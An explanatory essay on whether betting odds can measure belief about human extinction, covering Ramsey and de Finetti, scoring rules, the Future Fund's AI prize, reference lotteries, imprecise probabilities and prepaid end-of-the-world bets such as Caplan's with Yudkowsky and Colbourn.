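# Betting odds as a measure of belief when the bet may never pay out

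## What it means to state a probability as betting odds

Betting odds have long been used to put a number on a belief. People asked how confident they are can answer "fairly" or "not very", but if asked what odds they would accept, they have to name a figure. Philosophers and economists have built on this idea since the 1920s. People who forecast the risk of human extinction have adopted it too, often stating a probability as the odds at which they would consider a bet fair. However, if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to settle the bet.

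Suppose a forecaster says there is a 15% chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction this century. (The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, gave 15% in 2022 for a catastrophe of roughly this kind.) A colleague who thinks this far too high offers to sell her a ticket for $15 that pays $100 if AI wipes out humanity. The price matches her stated probability, but she would be foolish to buy the ticket even for $1, because she could never collect. He would gladly sell it for $1 whatever he believed, since he would never have to pay. So her refusal and his offer are not evidence of what either of them believes about the risk.

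She may still mean the 15% precisely. How people came to use bets to measure belief helps explain what went wrong with the ticket.

### From a credence to odds and back

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Fair betting odds are the odds at which that person would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet on the proposition. A credence of p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so a credence of 0.15 gives odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or 3 to 17. Conversely, odds of a to b correspond to a credence of a/(a + b), so odds of 3 to 17 give 3/20, or 0.15. Bookmakers reverse the pair and quote the odds against, which here are 17 to 3. Odds of 500 to 1 against correspond to a credence of 1/501, about 0.2%, ignoring the bookmaker's margin.

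The ticket price is a third way to state the same probability. If the ticket pays $100 when the proposition is true and nothing when it is false, its fair price is $15. A buyer has a 0.15 probability of gaining $85 and a 0.85 probability of losing $15. The expected gain and expected loss are both $12.75, so they cancel.

The philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson define a fair bet as one that a person is equally willing to buy or sell, and her betting rate as the price divided by the prize. They assume this rate is the same for all bets she considers fair. This excludes someone who pays $15 for a $100 ticket but only $100 for a $1,000 ticket. She has no single betting rate, but it would be odd to conclude that her opinion changed with the size of the prize.

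### How Ramsey and de Finetti turned bets into a measure

We can ask people what they believe, as Baccelli (2015) acknowledges in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, but economists usually prefer to infer beliefs from choices, partly to make sure that people are ready to act on those beliefs. Bets suit this purpose because a bettor tries only to profit from how the world turns out, without trying to change it.

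The approach goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes de Finetti's definition, in which a person has to name the rate p at which she would exchange a sum S, payable only if some event happens, for the certain sum pS. That rate is her probability for the event. She has to name a rate, so she cannot decline to bet, and S can be negative, in which case she is selling the bet rather than buying it. Suppose the bet pays $100 and she thinks the chance is 15%. If she names 25%, she may have to pay $25 for a bet she values at $15, and if she names 5%, she may have to sell it for $5. Either way, she expects to lose $10.

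Ramsey called the method "fundamentally sound" but found several problems with it. Placing a bet can change the opinion it was supposed to measure. In the encyclopedia's example, a large bet on sleeping well tonight may well keep the bettor awake. People also enjoy or dislike gambling, and an observer cannot easily separate that from what they think of the odds. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so large prizes distort the price. De Finetti proposed keeping the prizes small, but Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother about small amounts.

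Ramsey's own way out was to measure prizes in utility, meaning how much a person values an outcome, and to treat every choice as a kind of bet. He first looked for a proposition whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss, and to which she gives probability one half. With that as a yardstick he could put numbers on how much she values everything else. Suppose she is then indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if X is true and C if it is false. Her credence in X is

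P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is the utility of each outcome. With utilities of 15 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C, the formula gives 0.15, as the ticket did. But it needs an outcome B that she can have when X is true and that she values more than C. If X is extinction, no prize that arrives afterwards will do.

In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey moved away from the psychological reading of his earlier essay. He treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

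### The Dutch book argument

Betting prices also supply an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Suppose a man gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning it. He should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if she wins and $50 for a ticket that returns $100 if she does not. He pays $110 for the pair and gets back $100, so he loses $10 whether or not she wins. If his numbers were 40% and 50%, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for $90 and collect $100.

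De Finetti called credences coherent if nobody can make a book against them that guarantees a loss. The argument also needed a converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved only in 1955. They showed that if betting rates obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss.

Coherence is a weak requirement. A person who gives extinction 15% and survival 85% is coherent, and so is one who gives them 0.01% and 99.99%, so the Dutch book argument rules out neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the sure loss occurs only if the parties place and settle the bets, and that anyone can avoid it by refusing to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal a fault in the beliefs themselves. Ramsey described the fault as letting choices depend on how someone presented the options, which he thought absurd.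 This reply can hold even if nobody places the bets, but it no longer relies on the loss of money.

### Paying for an honest number

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to report a credence, and it does not require an opponent on the other side of a bet. A sponsor can instead pay a forecaster by formula. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which she expects to earn most by reporting her true credence. In the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports r receives 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if the event happens and 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if it does not. If her credence is 0.15 and she reports 0.15, she expects

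0.15 × $27.75 + 0.85 × $97.75 = $87.25.

Reporting 0.05 lowers the expected payment to $86.25, and reporting 0.30 lowers it to $85.00. In general, a forecaster with credence p who reports r lowers their expected payment by 100 × (r − p)² dollars.

The quadratic rule gives forecasters little incentive to report the probabilities of rare events accurately. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1% gives up less than one cent, although her report is off by a factor of ten. Honesty still pays more, but the difference is so small that she might reasonably not bother to work it out. A sponsor could raise the payments, but the weak incentive is a problem even for rare events that everyone survives to collect the money.

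### What a bet needs, and what extinction takes away

For a bet to reveal what a bettor believes, four conditions have to hold:

- People can observe whether the event happened.
- The winner is able to collect.
- The loser is able to pay.
- The money is worth as much to the bettor if the event happens as if it does not.

The first three conditions make it possible to settle the bet, that is, to decide who won and transfer the money. A $10 bet on a football match meets all four conditions so easily that people rarely think about them, but none would hold after extinction.

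If humanity goes extinct before 2100, nobody will be left to observe it, so every bet that is settled will go against the person who expected extinction. Scores likewise favor the forecaster who reported the lower risk. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reported 15% receives $97.75 if humanity survives, while one who reported 1% receives $99.99. Survivors would see the same payments whether the risk had really been 15% or close to zero.

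If someone bets that the world will end and is right, they cannot collect and the bookmaker cannot pay. In *Place Your Doomsday Bets*, a report for CBS News, Rivers (1999) described the bets British customers were making in July 1999, the month for which Nostradamus had supposedly foretold terror descending on the world. Graham Sharpe of the bookmaker William Hill let customers choose their own odds on the end of the world, fairly confident that the firm would not have to pay if they were right. Matthew Dumbrell, a Londoner, took a million to one and planned to collect in heaven, where he believed even bookmakers go. Most customers wanted a betting slip to frame, though some sent in 26-page letters supporting their theories.

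Odds of a million to one normally convert to a probability of about 0.0001%. It would be a mistake to attribute that probability to Sharpe, who let his customers choose the odds because he expected never to pay out, or to a customer who bought the bet as a souvenir.

The condition about the worth of money is separate from the other three, and it would fail even if somebody solved the problem of payment. If a trustee paid the winner a week before the end, once the outcome was beyond doubt, the winner would collect in full but have almost nothing to spend the money on. Economists call it state-dependent utility when the same sum is worth more to a person in some outcomes than in others, and it can hide a belief in much less drastic cases. Baccelli imagines an expert on a foreign election who expects a certain candidate to win and regards his victory as an irreversible disaster for her country.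 She would care so little about money if he won that she will not bet on him. Anyone who watched her bets would conclude that she expected him to lose.

Together, these failures make betting odds independent of belief, rather than just a noisy measure of it. If money changes hands only at the end and the forecaster takes the extinction side at 3 to 17, she pays $15 if humanity survives and never receives her $85 if it does not. She can only lose, whatever the odds and whether her credence in extinction is 0.001% or 50%. On the opposite side, she can only win. Her betting rates are therefore 0 for extinction and 1 for survival. Although these rates don't reflect her beliefs, they are coherent, because they add up to 1 and are not open to a Dutch book.

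The scoring rule has the same problem. It can pay only if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecaster with credence p who reports r expects (1 − p) × 100 × (1 − r²) dollars. For any p below 1, that amount is largest when r is zero, so a rule designed to reward honesty instead rewards her for reporting that extinction is impossible. If her credence is 0.15, she expects about $83.09 for reporting it honestly and $85.00 for reporting zero.

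### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Much of this changes if some people live through the event. A pandemic that kills one person in twenty would be a historic disaster, but it would leave courts, banks and most bettors in place. Among the wagers that Rivers lists is a world war at 500 to 1, and a bookmaker might well have to pay out on one of those. (He lists it with the choose-your-own odds, so even this number is poor evidence of what William Hill thought.)

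If there may be survivors, the price of a ticket again depends on the buyer's credence, but no longer equals it. Suppose a buyer gives some catastrophe a 15% chance, and thinks that if it happens, there is a 40% chance that she is alive, the seller is alive and solvent, and somebody enforces the debt. If money keeps its value, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth 0.15 × 0.40 × $100, or $6, to her. An observer who read the price as her credence would report 6%, but could recover the 15% by dividing by the 40% if he knew it.

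In practice nobody knows the 40% very well, and money would not keep its value exactly. After a severe disaster a dollar might buy very little, or a bettor who had lost everything else might need it far more than before. Prices on survivable catastrophes can therefore mislead in either direction, and correcting them takes a separate judgement, but a correction is at least possible. As the chance of payment falls towards zero, the price falls with it. For extinction the ticket is worth nothing whatever the bettor's credence, so an observer trying to work out that credence from the price would have to divide zero by zero.

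## Stating fair odds without placing a bet

The simplest way around the settlement problem is for a forecaster to name the odds she would consider fair without betting, so nobody has to collect or pay. The Future Fund did this publicly in September 2022, when it announced a prize for changing its mind about AI.

### The Future Fund's prize

The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote that better answers to a few questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. By AGI he meant AI that would transform the economy about as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He listed three propositions, with his own credence in each and the credences that would win someone a prize. (The odds are conversions of his percentages.)

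| Proposition | Credence | Odds in favor | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and so goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential | 15% | 3 to 17 | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 1 to 4 | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 3 to 2 | 30% | none |

An analysis that moved one of these credences to a threshold would win $500,000, or $1.5 million if it moved either of the first two below 3% or above 75%.

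The 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead described his yearly probability of AGI's arrival as sloping down between 2022 and 2100, from about twice as high at the start as at the end. If the slope is straight and the total is 60%, about 41% falls before 2070. His credence that AGI arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe would therefore be about 0.41 × 0.15, or 6%. His credence in extinction alone would be lower, because the 15% also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

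Beckstead described these numbers as "what we would consider fair betting odds" and said they did not come from detailed published models. He did not invite anyone to bet against him.

The contest put real money at stake, but the payout depended on the fund's opinion, not on what AI eventually did, so the fund could pay within months. But the fund also judged whether its own opinion had changed, and would owe at least $500,000 if it admitted that it had. As a check, Beckstead planned a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term forecasts, who could recommend $200,000 or more for an entry that the fund had wrongly denied one of the largest prizes.

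None of this was properly tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 while the contest was still open, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, said it was very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize.

### What the talk of odds adds

Calling the 15% fair odds makes clear that it is one person's degree of belief. If Beckstead had written only "15%", readers might have taken it for a model's output or the frequency of similar disasters in the past.

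Fair odds also have to be odds at which a person would be equally willing to take either side of the bet. Someone who worries about AI may be tempted to overstate the risk to be on the safe side, as an engineer might overestimate the load on a bridge. But if she thinks the chance of extinction is 15% and announces 30%, she can notice, without placing a bet, that she wouldn't want to bet on extinction at the odds she called fair.

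Odds also show how much two people disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2043 a 15% chance and another gives it 3%. If the second sells the first an $8 ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, the buyer expects to gain $7 and the seller $5. They now know they hold different beliefs and aren't just using the word "unlikely" differently.

For more on this conception of probability, Beckstead recommended *The Logic of Decision*, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey starts from how a person ranks propositions by how much she would like each to be true, and works back to credences and values that would explain the ranking. His theory does not need a bookmaker, because she can rank "humanity survives the century" above "humanity goes extinct" without expecting a payment in either case.

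Leaving the bet hypothetical may even be an advantage, because it avoids Ramsey's worry that a bet can change the opinion it measures. Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss this problem in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. Suppose a researcher at a leading AI company offers a forecaster generous odds against AGI by 2043. He may know something she doesn't, so she might reasonably lower her credence in AGI before she answers him. If she is only stating odds, she can stipulate that her imaginary opponent has no information she lacks.

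### Later forecasts without the odds

Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, was the next large funder to run such a contest. It offered $225,000 for essays on much the same questions and described its contest as the spiritual successor to the Future Fund's. It reported the credences of an anonymous panel of its staff as probability ranges rather than odds, and did not mention bets. The panelists gave AGI by 2043 a probability between about 10% and 45%. For an existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070, they gave between about 5% and 50%, which is equivalent to odds between 1 to 19 and evens.

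Those ranges describe disagreement between people, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the panelist at 5% was sure of her number or guessing. Essays could also win by changing the shape of a panelist's probability distribution without changing its central estimate, and a single pair of odds would often not show that change. If an essay persuaded her that AGI was more likely in 2040 than in 2030, her odds on AGI by 2043 might not move.

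Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 submissions. In the forum discussion that followed, Schukraft warned readers not to assume that the winning entries had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton".

Forecasting groups also ask for percentages, but these don't always measure the same thing. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030, and it reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow may still give the other scenarios a total of 20%, because she expects a fifth of the panel to choose them.

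### Comparing extinction with balls in an urn

A reference lottery gets a number out of someone without any money odds, by comparing an uncertain event with a draw whose chances everyone knows. To find a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2043, an interviewer could proceed as follows:

1. He offers her two ways to win the same $100 in 2043. She can win if AGI has arrived, or she can win if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 turns out to be red.
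2. He puts 50 red balls in the urn. She prefers the urn, so her credence in AGI is below 50%.
3. He cuts the number to 10. She now prefers to rely on AGI, so her credence is above 10%.
4. He adjusts the number until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at 20 red balls, her credence is 20%.

Because the prize is the same on both sides, her wealth and her appetite for risk don't matter. She only has to want the $100, and want it equally whether or not AGI has arrived.

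With extinction in place of AGI, she will choose the urn even if it holds a single red ball. The urn at least pays her if humanity survives, whereas the other ticket pays only when she is dead. Let p be her credence in extinction, v the value of the prize to her if humanity survives, and w its value if humanity does not. If the draw has no connection with extinction, she is indifferent when the proportion of red balls is

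q = pw / (pw + (1 − p)v).

When w equals v, q equals p and the method works. If her credence is 15% and the prize is worth a tenth as much to her in the extinction case, q is about 1.7%. If the prize is worth nothing in that case, q is zero for any credence short of certainty. The urn removes the money odds, but the method still needs a prize that the winner can enjoy.

Another version has no prize and makes extinction the stake. The interviewer asks the forecaster to imagine swapping the real risk from AI for a draw from the urn. A red ball means that humanity goes extinct, a white ball means that AI never causes extinction, and everything else about AI stays the same. With 50 red balls she would rather keep the real risk, and with 5 she would rather swap. If she is indifferent at 15, her credence is 15%. How bad she thinks extinction would be doesn't affect the comparison, as long as she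 cares whether it happens and doesn't mind whether AI or the draw causes it.

The condition that everything else stays the same matters a great deal. Suppose she values extinction at 0, survival without advanced AI at 100 and survival with it at 120. Keeping the real risk is then worth 0.85 × 120, or 102, to her. If the swap also took away the benefits of AI, she would refuse it even with no red balls in the urn, because it would be worth only 100. An observer might then conclude that she saw no danger.

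This version resolves the objection about the prize, but nobody can carry out the swap, so she loses nothing by answering carelessly. Some people will also refuse to choose because they find gambling with humanity's survival repugnant.

The interviewer could simply ask which is more likely, extinction or a red ball. The urn then works as a ruler, and with 1,000 balls it can help people separate 1% from 0.1%. However, a ruler needs accurate markings. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum used a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election as his yardstick and judged AGI by the end of 2032 to be much less likely than that. He had put the yardstick at 1 in 1,000, until he found that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given the independent Evan McMullin 1 in 5,000 in 2016. His upper limit for AGI fell by a factor of five, although he had learned nothing about AI. (Even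 the 1 in 5,000 rested partly on a guess about how the House of Representatives would vote.)

### Belief without a disposition to bet

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to explain belief through bets. Kardaun and colleagues (2003) ask whether de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage got the order wrong by starting with betting behaviour and working out belief from it. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek go further, arguing that nobody has successfully reduced degrees of belief to betting behaviour, measured them by it, or analyzed them in terms of preferences. They would treat "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, justified by its role in the best theory of rational belief and decision.

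The example of extinction supports their case. The forecaster can never collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so her betting rate is zero. If her credence were the same thing as her betting rate, she would be certain that humanity will survive, which she plainly isn't. It makes more sense to say that she has a credence the bet fails to reveal.

This objection weakens Beckstead's explanation of his numbers more than the numbers themselves. If belief does not consist in a readiness to bet, a person can believe something to degree 0.15 even where no sensible bet exists. "Fair betting odds" is then a comparison that can help others understand how confident she is, even if it is imperfect.

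### Whether one number is enough

Someone with a real opinion about AI may still not have one as definite as 15%. The dispute came up over a related forecast in Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* for Coefficient Giving. Davidson treated AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts at AGI and estimated how likely further attempts were to succeed. After weighting several versions of the calculation, he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and stressed that the figures depended on highly subjective judgements. Beckstead cited the 8% when he explained his own views.

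Hájek and Strasser reviewed a draft when the figure was still 7.3%. They wrote that the figure's precision "belies the vagueness of the question", and they thought the inputs were vague too. They favored a wider range and raised the possibility that such evidence permits no precise probability. The claim that no precise probability is permissible is stronger than the claim that reasonable people could give anything from 1% to 18%, since each of those people could still have definite odds.

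The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, was also uncomfortable with a single probability. He compared a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. Most people would give heads a probability of one half in both cases, but that number doesn't show how much less they know about the second coin. Neither reviewer argued that Davidson's estimate was too high or too low. Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen.

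The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) introduces an alternative that represents a person's opinion with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a forecaster's set for AGI by 2043 runs from 10% to 45%. On a common reading, she would buy a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then for $10 or less, sell one for $45 or more, and could refuse to do either at prices in between. She has no fair betting odds, because refusing both sides is different from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent at $20, she would buy at $19, but with an imprecise credence she may refuse at $19 too.

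Defenders of single numbers can reply that this freedom to refuse may lead her to pass up a sure profit. Suppose someone offers her, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2043, and later, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. Both prices fall inside her range, so she may turn both down, even though the pair costs $90 and is certain to pay $100. She can answer that she would buy the pair if she saw both offers coming. That works for this pair of tickets, but people usually don't know in advance what they will be offered.

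Halpern thought it more important to ask how the probabilities would guide decisions, which Davidson illustrated in his reply. Suppose a funder values investing in AI safety at 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and values not investing at 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted opinions, four hold that AGI is far away and one that it is near. Averaging them gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, so investing has an expected value of 0.6, which is less than 1, and the funder should keep the money. Halpern prefers a rule that minimises the largest weighted regret. The funder could regret investing by 1 and not investing by 2, so this rule favours investing. Someone who knows only the 20% average cannot apply the rule. Davidson accepted that merging the opinions into one number suits people who maximise expected utility but may not suit others.

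The Future Fund needed less precision than "15%" suggests. Beckstead called himself only "roughly" indifferent, and he offered the main prizes for moving the estimate to 7% or 35%, because large changes would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. A funder who would make the same grants at 10% as at 20% loses little by publishing 15%, provided nobody relies on the exact figure.

### Indifference that nobody tests

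Halpern also remarked that he would not bet money on Davidson's conclusions, and he asked whether Davidson would really stake large sums on them. Someone could offer Davidson such a bet, since people would still be around to pay under most outcomes of a bet on AGI by 2036. A bet on extinction provides no such check, because nobody would be left to pay if it happened. A forecaster who claims to be indifferent at odds of 3 to 17 could have said 1 to 9 without losing any money, and her indifference may just be a feeling that 15% sounds about right. Surveys suggest that such feelings can shift considerably with the wording of the question.

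One reply is that a disposition can be real even if nobody ever triggers it. A glass can be fragile even if it has never fallen. But we know it is fragile because we have seen similar glasses break. The nearest equivalent for a forecaster is her record on questions that do get answered, and Beckstead himself noted that superforecasters had only demonstrated superior records on shorter-term events. A good record of predicting elections a year ahead is a weak reason to trust a person's 15% estimate for extinction.

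A better reply is that people act on their credences. Ramsey treated every choice as a kind of bet, and a funder makes large bets that others can observe before any extinction happens. Suppose she can spend $10 million either on a project that she expects to remove one hundredth of the extinction risk or on something else that she values as much as cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If her credence in extinction is 15%, the project cuts the risk by 0.15 points and she should fund it, but if her credence is 1.5%, it cuts the risk by only 0.015 points and she should not. The two options are equally good at 5%, so if she funds the project, her credence is probably at least that high.

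This is evidence, but it shows only that her credence is above a break-even point, which depends on her other beliefs. If she expects the same project to remove a twentieth of the risk, that point is 1%. An observer who sees only the grant cannot tell whether the funder thinks extinction is fairly likely or has great faith in the project.

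## Paying the pessimist first

People can bet real money on extinction if one side pays before the outcome is known. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has made two such bets. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says betting on the end of the world is easy: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." If the world ends, the pessimist has had "extra spending money during the Last Days". If it doesn't, the optimist gets back more than he paid.

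His colleague Garett Jones made the same case on the economics site Econlib (2012), calling the contract an "uninsurance policy". An ordinary insurer collects premiums and pays out when something goes wrong. Jones's prophet of doom also collects money at the start, but she pays out only if things turn out fine. The other party is fairly sure of a good outcome, so to him the deal looks much like any other investment.

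### How the money moves

Suppose the optimist pays the pessimist $100 today, and she agrees to pay him $200 on a set date if the world still exists. (Bettors usually index the $200 to inflation.)

| | Today | On the due date | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, if the world ends first | receives $100 | pays nothing | gains $100 |
| Pessimist, if the world survives | receives $100 | pays $200 | loses $100 |
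| Optimist, if the world ends first | pays $100 | receives nothing | loses $100 |
| Optimist, if the world survives | pays $100 | receives $200 | gains $100 |

This bet requires no payment after extinction. The pessimist receives her money first and owes a later payment only if humanity survives to the agreed date. The forecaster who would not pay even $1 for a $100 extinction ticket could sensibly accept this bet, because she is paid while she is alive.

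Prepayment removes the risk that the optimist won't pay, but the pessimist must still be able to pay if she loses. She also needs time to enjoy the money, because $100 is worth little to her if it arrives the day before the end.

### The break-even credence

Let S be the sum the optimist pays now, R the sum the pessimist repays if the world survives, and p her credence that the world ends before the due date. Ignoring interest, she expects to gain

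S − (1 − p)R.

This is zero when

p = 1 − S/R.

If the pessimist receives $100 and may have to repay $200, she breaks even at a credence of 50%. This matches the table, since she stands to gain or lose $100. If she had to repay four times what she received, she would break even at 75%, and at ten times, 90%. A forecaster with a credence of 15% breaks even when she repays about $117.65 for every $100, and ordinary interest on the $100 could exceed the $17.65 difference within a few years.

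If both people accept the bet at $100 against $200, her credence is at least 50% and his is at most 50%. Even if both care only about the money and are sure she will repay, the terms don't narrow these ranges any further. Her credence could be 51% or 99%, and his could be 49% or one in a billion.

Other prices would narrow the range. If she accepts a repayment of $200 but refuses one of $400, her credence lies between 50% and 75%, and further offers could in principle narrow it to a single figure. The best-known bettors agreed only to double the money, so each has revealed at most which side of 50% they are on.

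A refusal is harder to interpret. Someone who thinks extinction 90% likely might turn the bet down because she dislikes gambling or couldn't pay the $200 if humanity survived.

### Early versions

The idea is older than Caplan's bets. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a version that used gold. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it to happen in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, and the first pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would reveal when people expected an apocalypse. He gave up the idea after the economist Robin Hanson objected that it would mostly reveal interest rates.

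Yudkowsky did make some bets of this type, though. The registry of members' bets on the forum LessWrong lists one from 2008 with a user called Unknown, who paid him $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly to humans and the world doesn't end. Accepting these terms implies only that he gave that outcome at most a 1% chance. It doesn't imply that he put the chance of extinction at 99%, because he also owes nothing if nobody ever builds such an AI, and he could have accepted simply because he thought superintelligence very unlikely.

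In another bet in the registry, with a user called MixedNuts, one party pays $100 in 2012 and the other repays $200 in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, with disease, old age and work. Neither party is likely to be alive by then, and either a utopia or extinction would cancel the debt.

### The bets since 2017

The table lists the prepaid extinction bets with published terms since then, with the optimist first. All the repayments are adjusted for inflation.

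| Bettors | Paid in advance | Repayment | Due | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in January 2017 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | 50% |
| Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 50% |
| Another donor and Colbourn | $5,000 by March 2025 | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | 33% to 57% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 by April 21, 2026 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | 50% |

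Much of the 2017 agreement, which Yudkowsky wrote and Caplan (2017) published in full, defines what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth" when 2030 begins. Nobody can reopen the question by arguing that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us. Yudkowsky wins if an AI outside human control has left no such humans and is putting most of the resources humanity could have used in the cosmos toward things of little value. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI that does what that person wants, but not if someone builds an AI because it seems like a great idea and turns it loose. If the official price index goes "totally bogus", they will agree on another.

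Most of this wording does not affect the payoffs. Caplan could not collect after extinction from any cause, and he wrote that he would happily have offered the same odds on all causes together. The break-even figure therefore applies to extinction from any cause, not just from AI.

The distinction between extinction and lesser disasters matters much more. If an AI started a nuclear war that killed 90% of people, Yudkowsky would have been right about nearly everything that worried him and would still owe $200.

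The 2024 bet was far larger. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, explains that he had become sceptical of work on existential risk and wanted more money to give to animal welfare. He looked for someone very worried about AI and thought of Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must send €20,000, adjusted by the US consumer price index from April 2024, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. If Grilo dies first or can't decide, the money goes to the last organization he named, which was The Humane League when they made the bet.

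Colbourn said he thought AGI was zero to five years away and that, if it came, the chance of doom was about 90%. Grilo guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year over the next decade, or roughly one in three million over the life of the bet. The terms of the bet imply only that Grilo's credence was at most 50%, a limit more than a million times higher than his own estimate.

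In the discussion of the post, Colbourn put the chance that doom would prevent him from having to repay at 50%. Grilo added that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a small amount. If so, his credence was just below the break-even point when he accepted the bet, although the formula would have put it above that point.

Colbourn's 2025 bet was a pair of conditional gifts. A donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised two payments, each conditional on more than a billion people being alive on its date. His break-even credence depends on when he expected the catastrophe. If he thought it would come before July 2026 or not at all, he would break even at a credence of 33%, because the catastrophe would spare him both payments. If he thought it could come only between the two dates, he would need a credence of 57% to break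 even. The condition was met in July 2026, so the first payment fell due.

Colbourn then took the same terms from Caplan that Yudkowsky had accepted in 2017, but with $250 against $500. Caplan announced the bet in his newsletter, *Bet On It* (2026), on April 21 and wrote that he had already paid, though he didn't say on what day. He also wrote that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him "until now". Colbourn says he tried to interest Caplan in one in 2024, without success. No other prepaid bet on extinction seems to have followed by early October 2026.

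Caplan thought his second bet was much better than his first, because he stood to double his money in less than 4 years instead of about 12. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

The formula gives 50% for both bets, but reaching 50% in the shorter time requires a much higher yearly risk. With a constant hazard rate (the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't yet), the 2017 terms break even at about 5% a year and the 2026 terms at about 17%.

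### Getting the money back

A pessimist who spends the money enjoying her last years, as Caplan suggests, may have nothing left when the debt falls due. Forum users worked through this problem in *Betting on bad futures* (2012), a discussion of Jones's proposal. Alice expects the world to end in a year and Bob doesn't. Alice will spend all her money by then, so Bob, who expects this, won't give her any. One user remarked that believing in doom next year is evidence that a person is a bad credit risk. Jones likewise told would-be prophets that their barrier to riches was their "own trustworthiness", not the apocalypse.

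The risk of default also changes what the bet reveals. Let d be the chance that the repayment arrives if the world survives. The optimist now breaks even at a credence in extinction of

1 − S/(dR).

An optimist who pays $100 now for a promise of $200 later, with a 90% chance of being repaid if humanity survives, breaks even when the chance of extinction is 44%. If the chance of repayment is only 50%, he should refuse if he sees any risk of extinction. Jones suggested that someone who receives $1 now should promise $2 in 12 years if she can offer collateral, and maybe $4 if she can't. He didn't explain the $4, but it is the right compensation if pessimists without collateral repay half as often as those with it.

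If the pessimist also expects to default half the time, and would suffer no penalty for it, the same formula applies to her. She could then take $100 now and promise to repay $200 later, even if she were certain that the world would survive. The risk of default therefore makes the optimist's acceptance stronger evidence of optimism and the pessimist's acceptance weaker evidence of pessimism.

Grilo did a calculation of this kind before he paid. He expected his investments to grow by a factor of about 1.2 over the period, while Colbourn was promising a factor of 2, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum on average. He expected to receive 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him about himself. With the chance of extinction at one in three million, almost all of the risk he was weighing was that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

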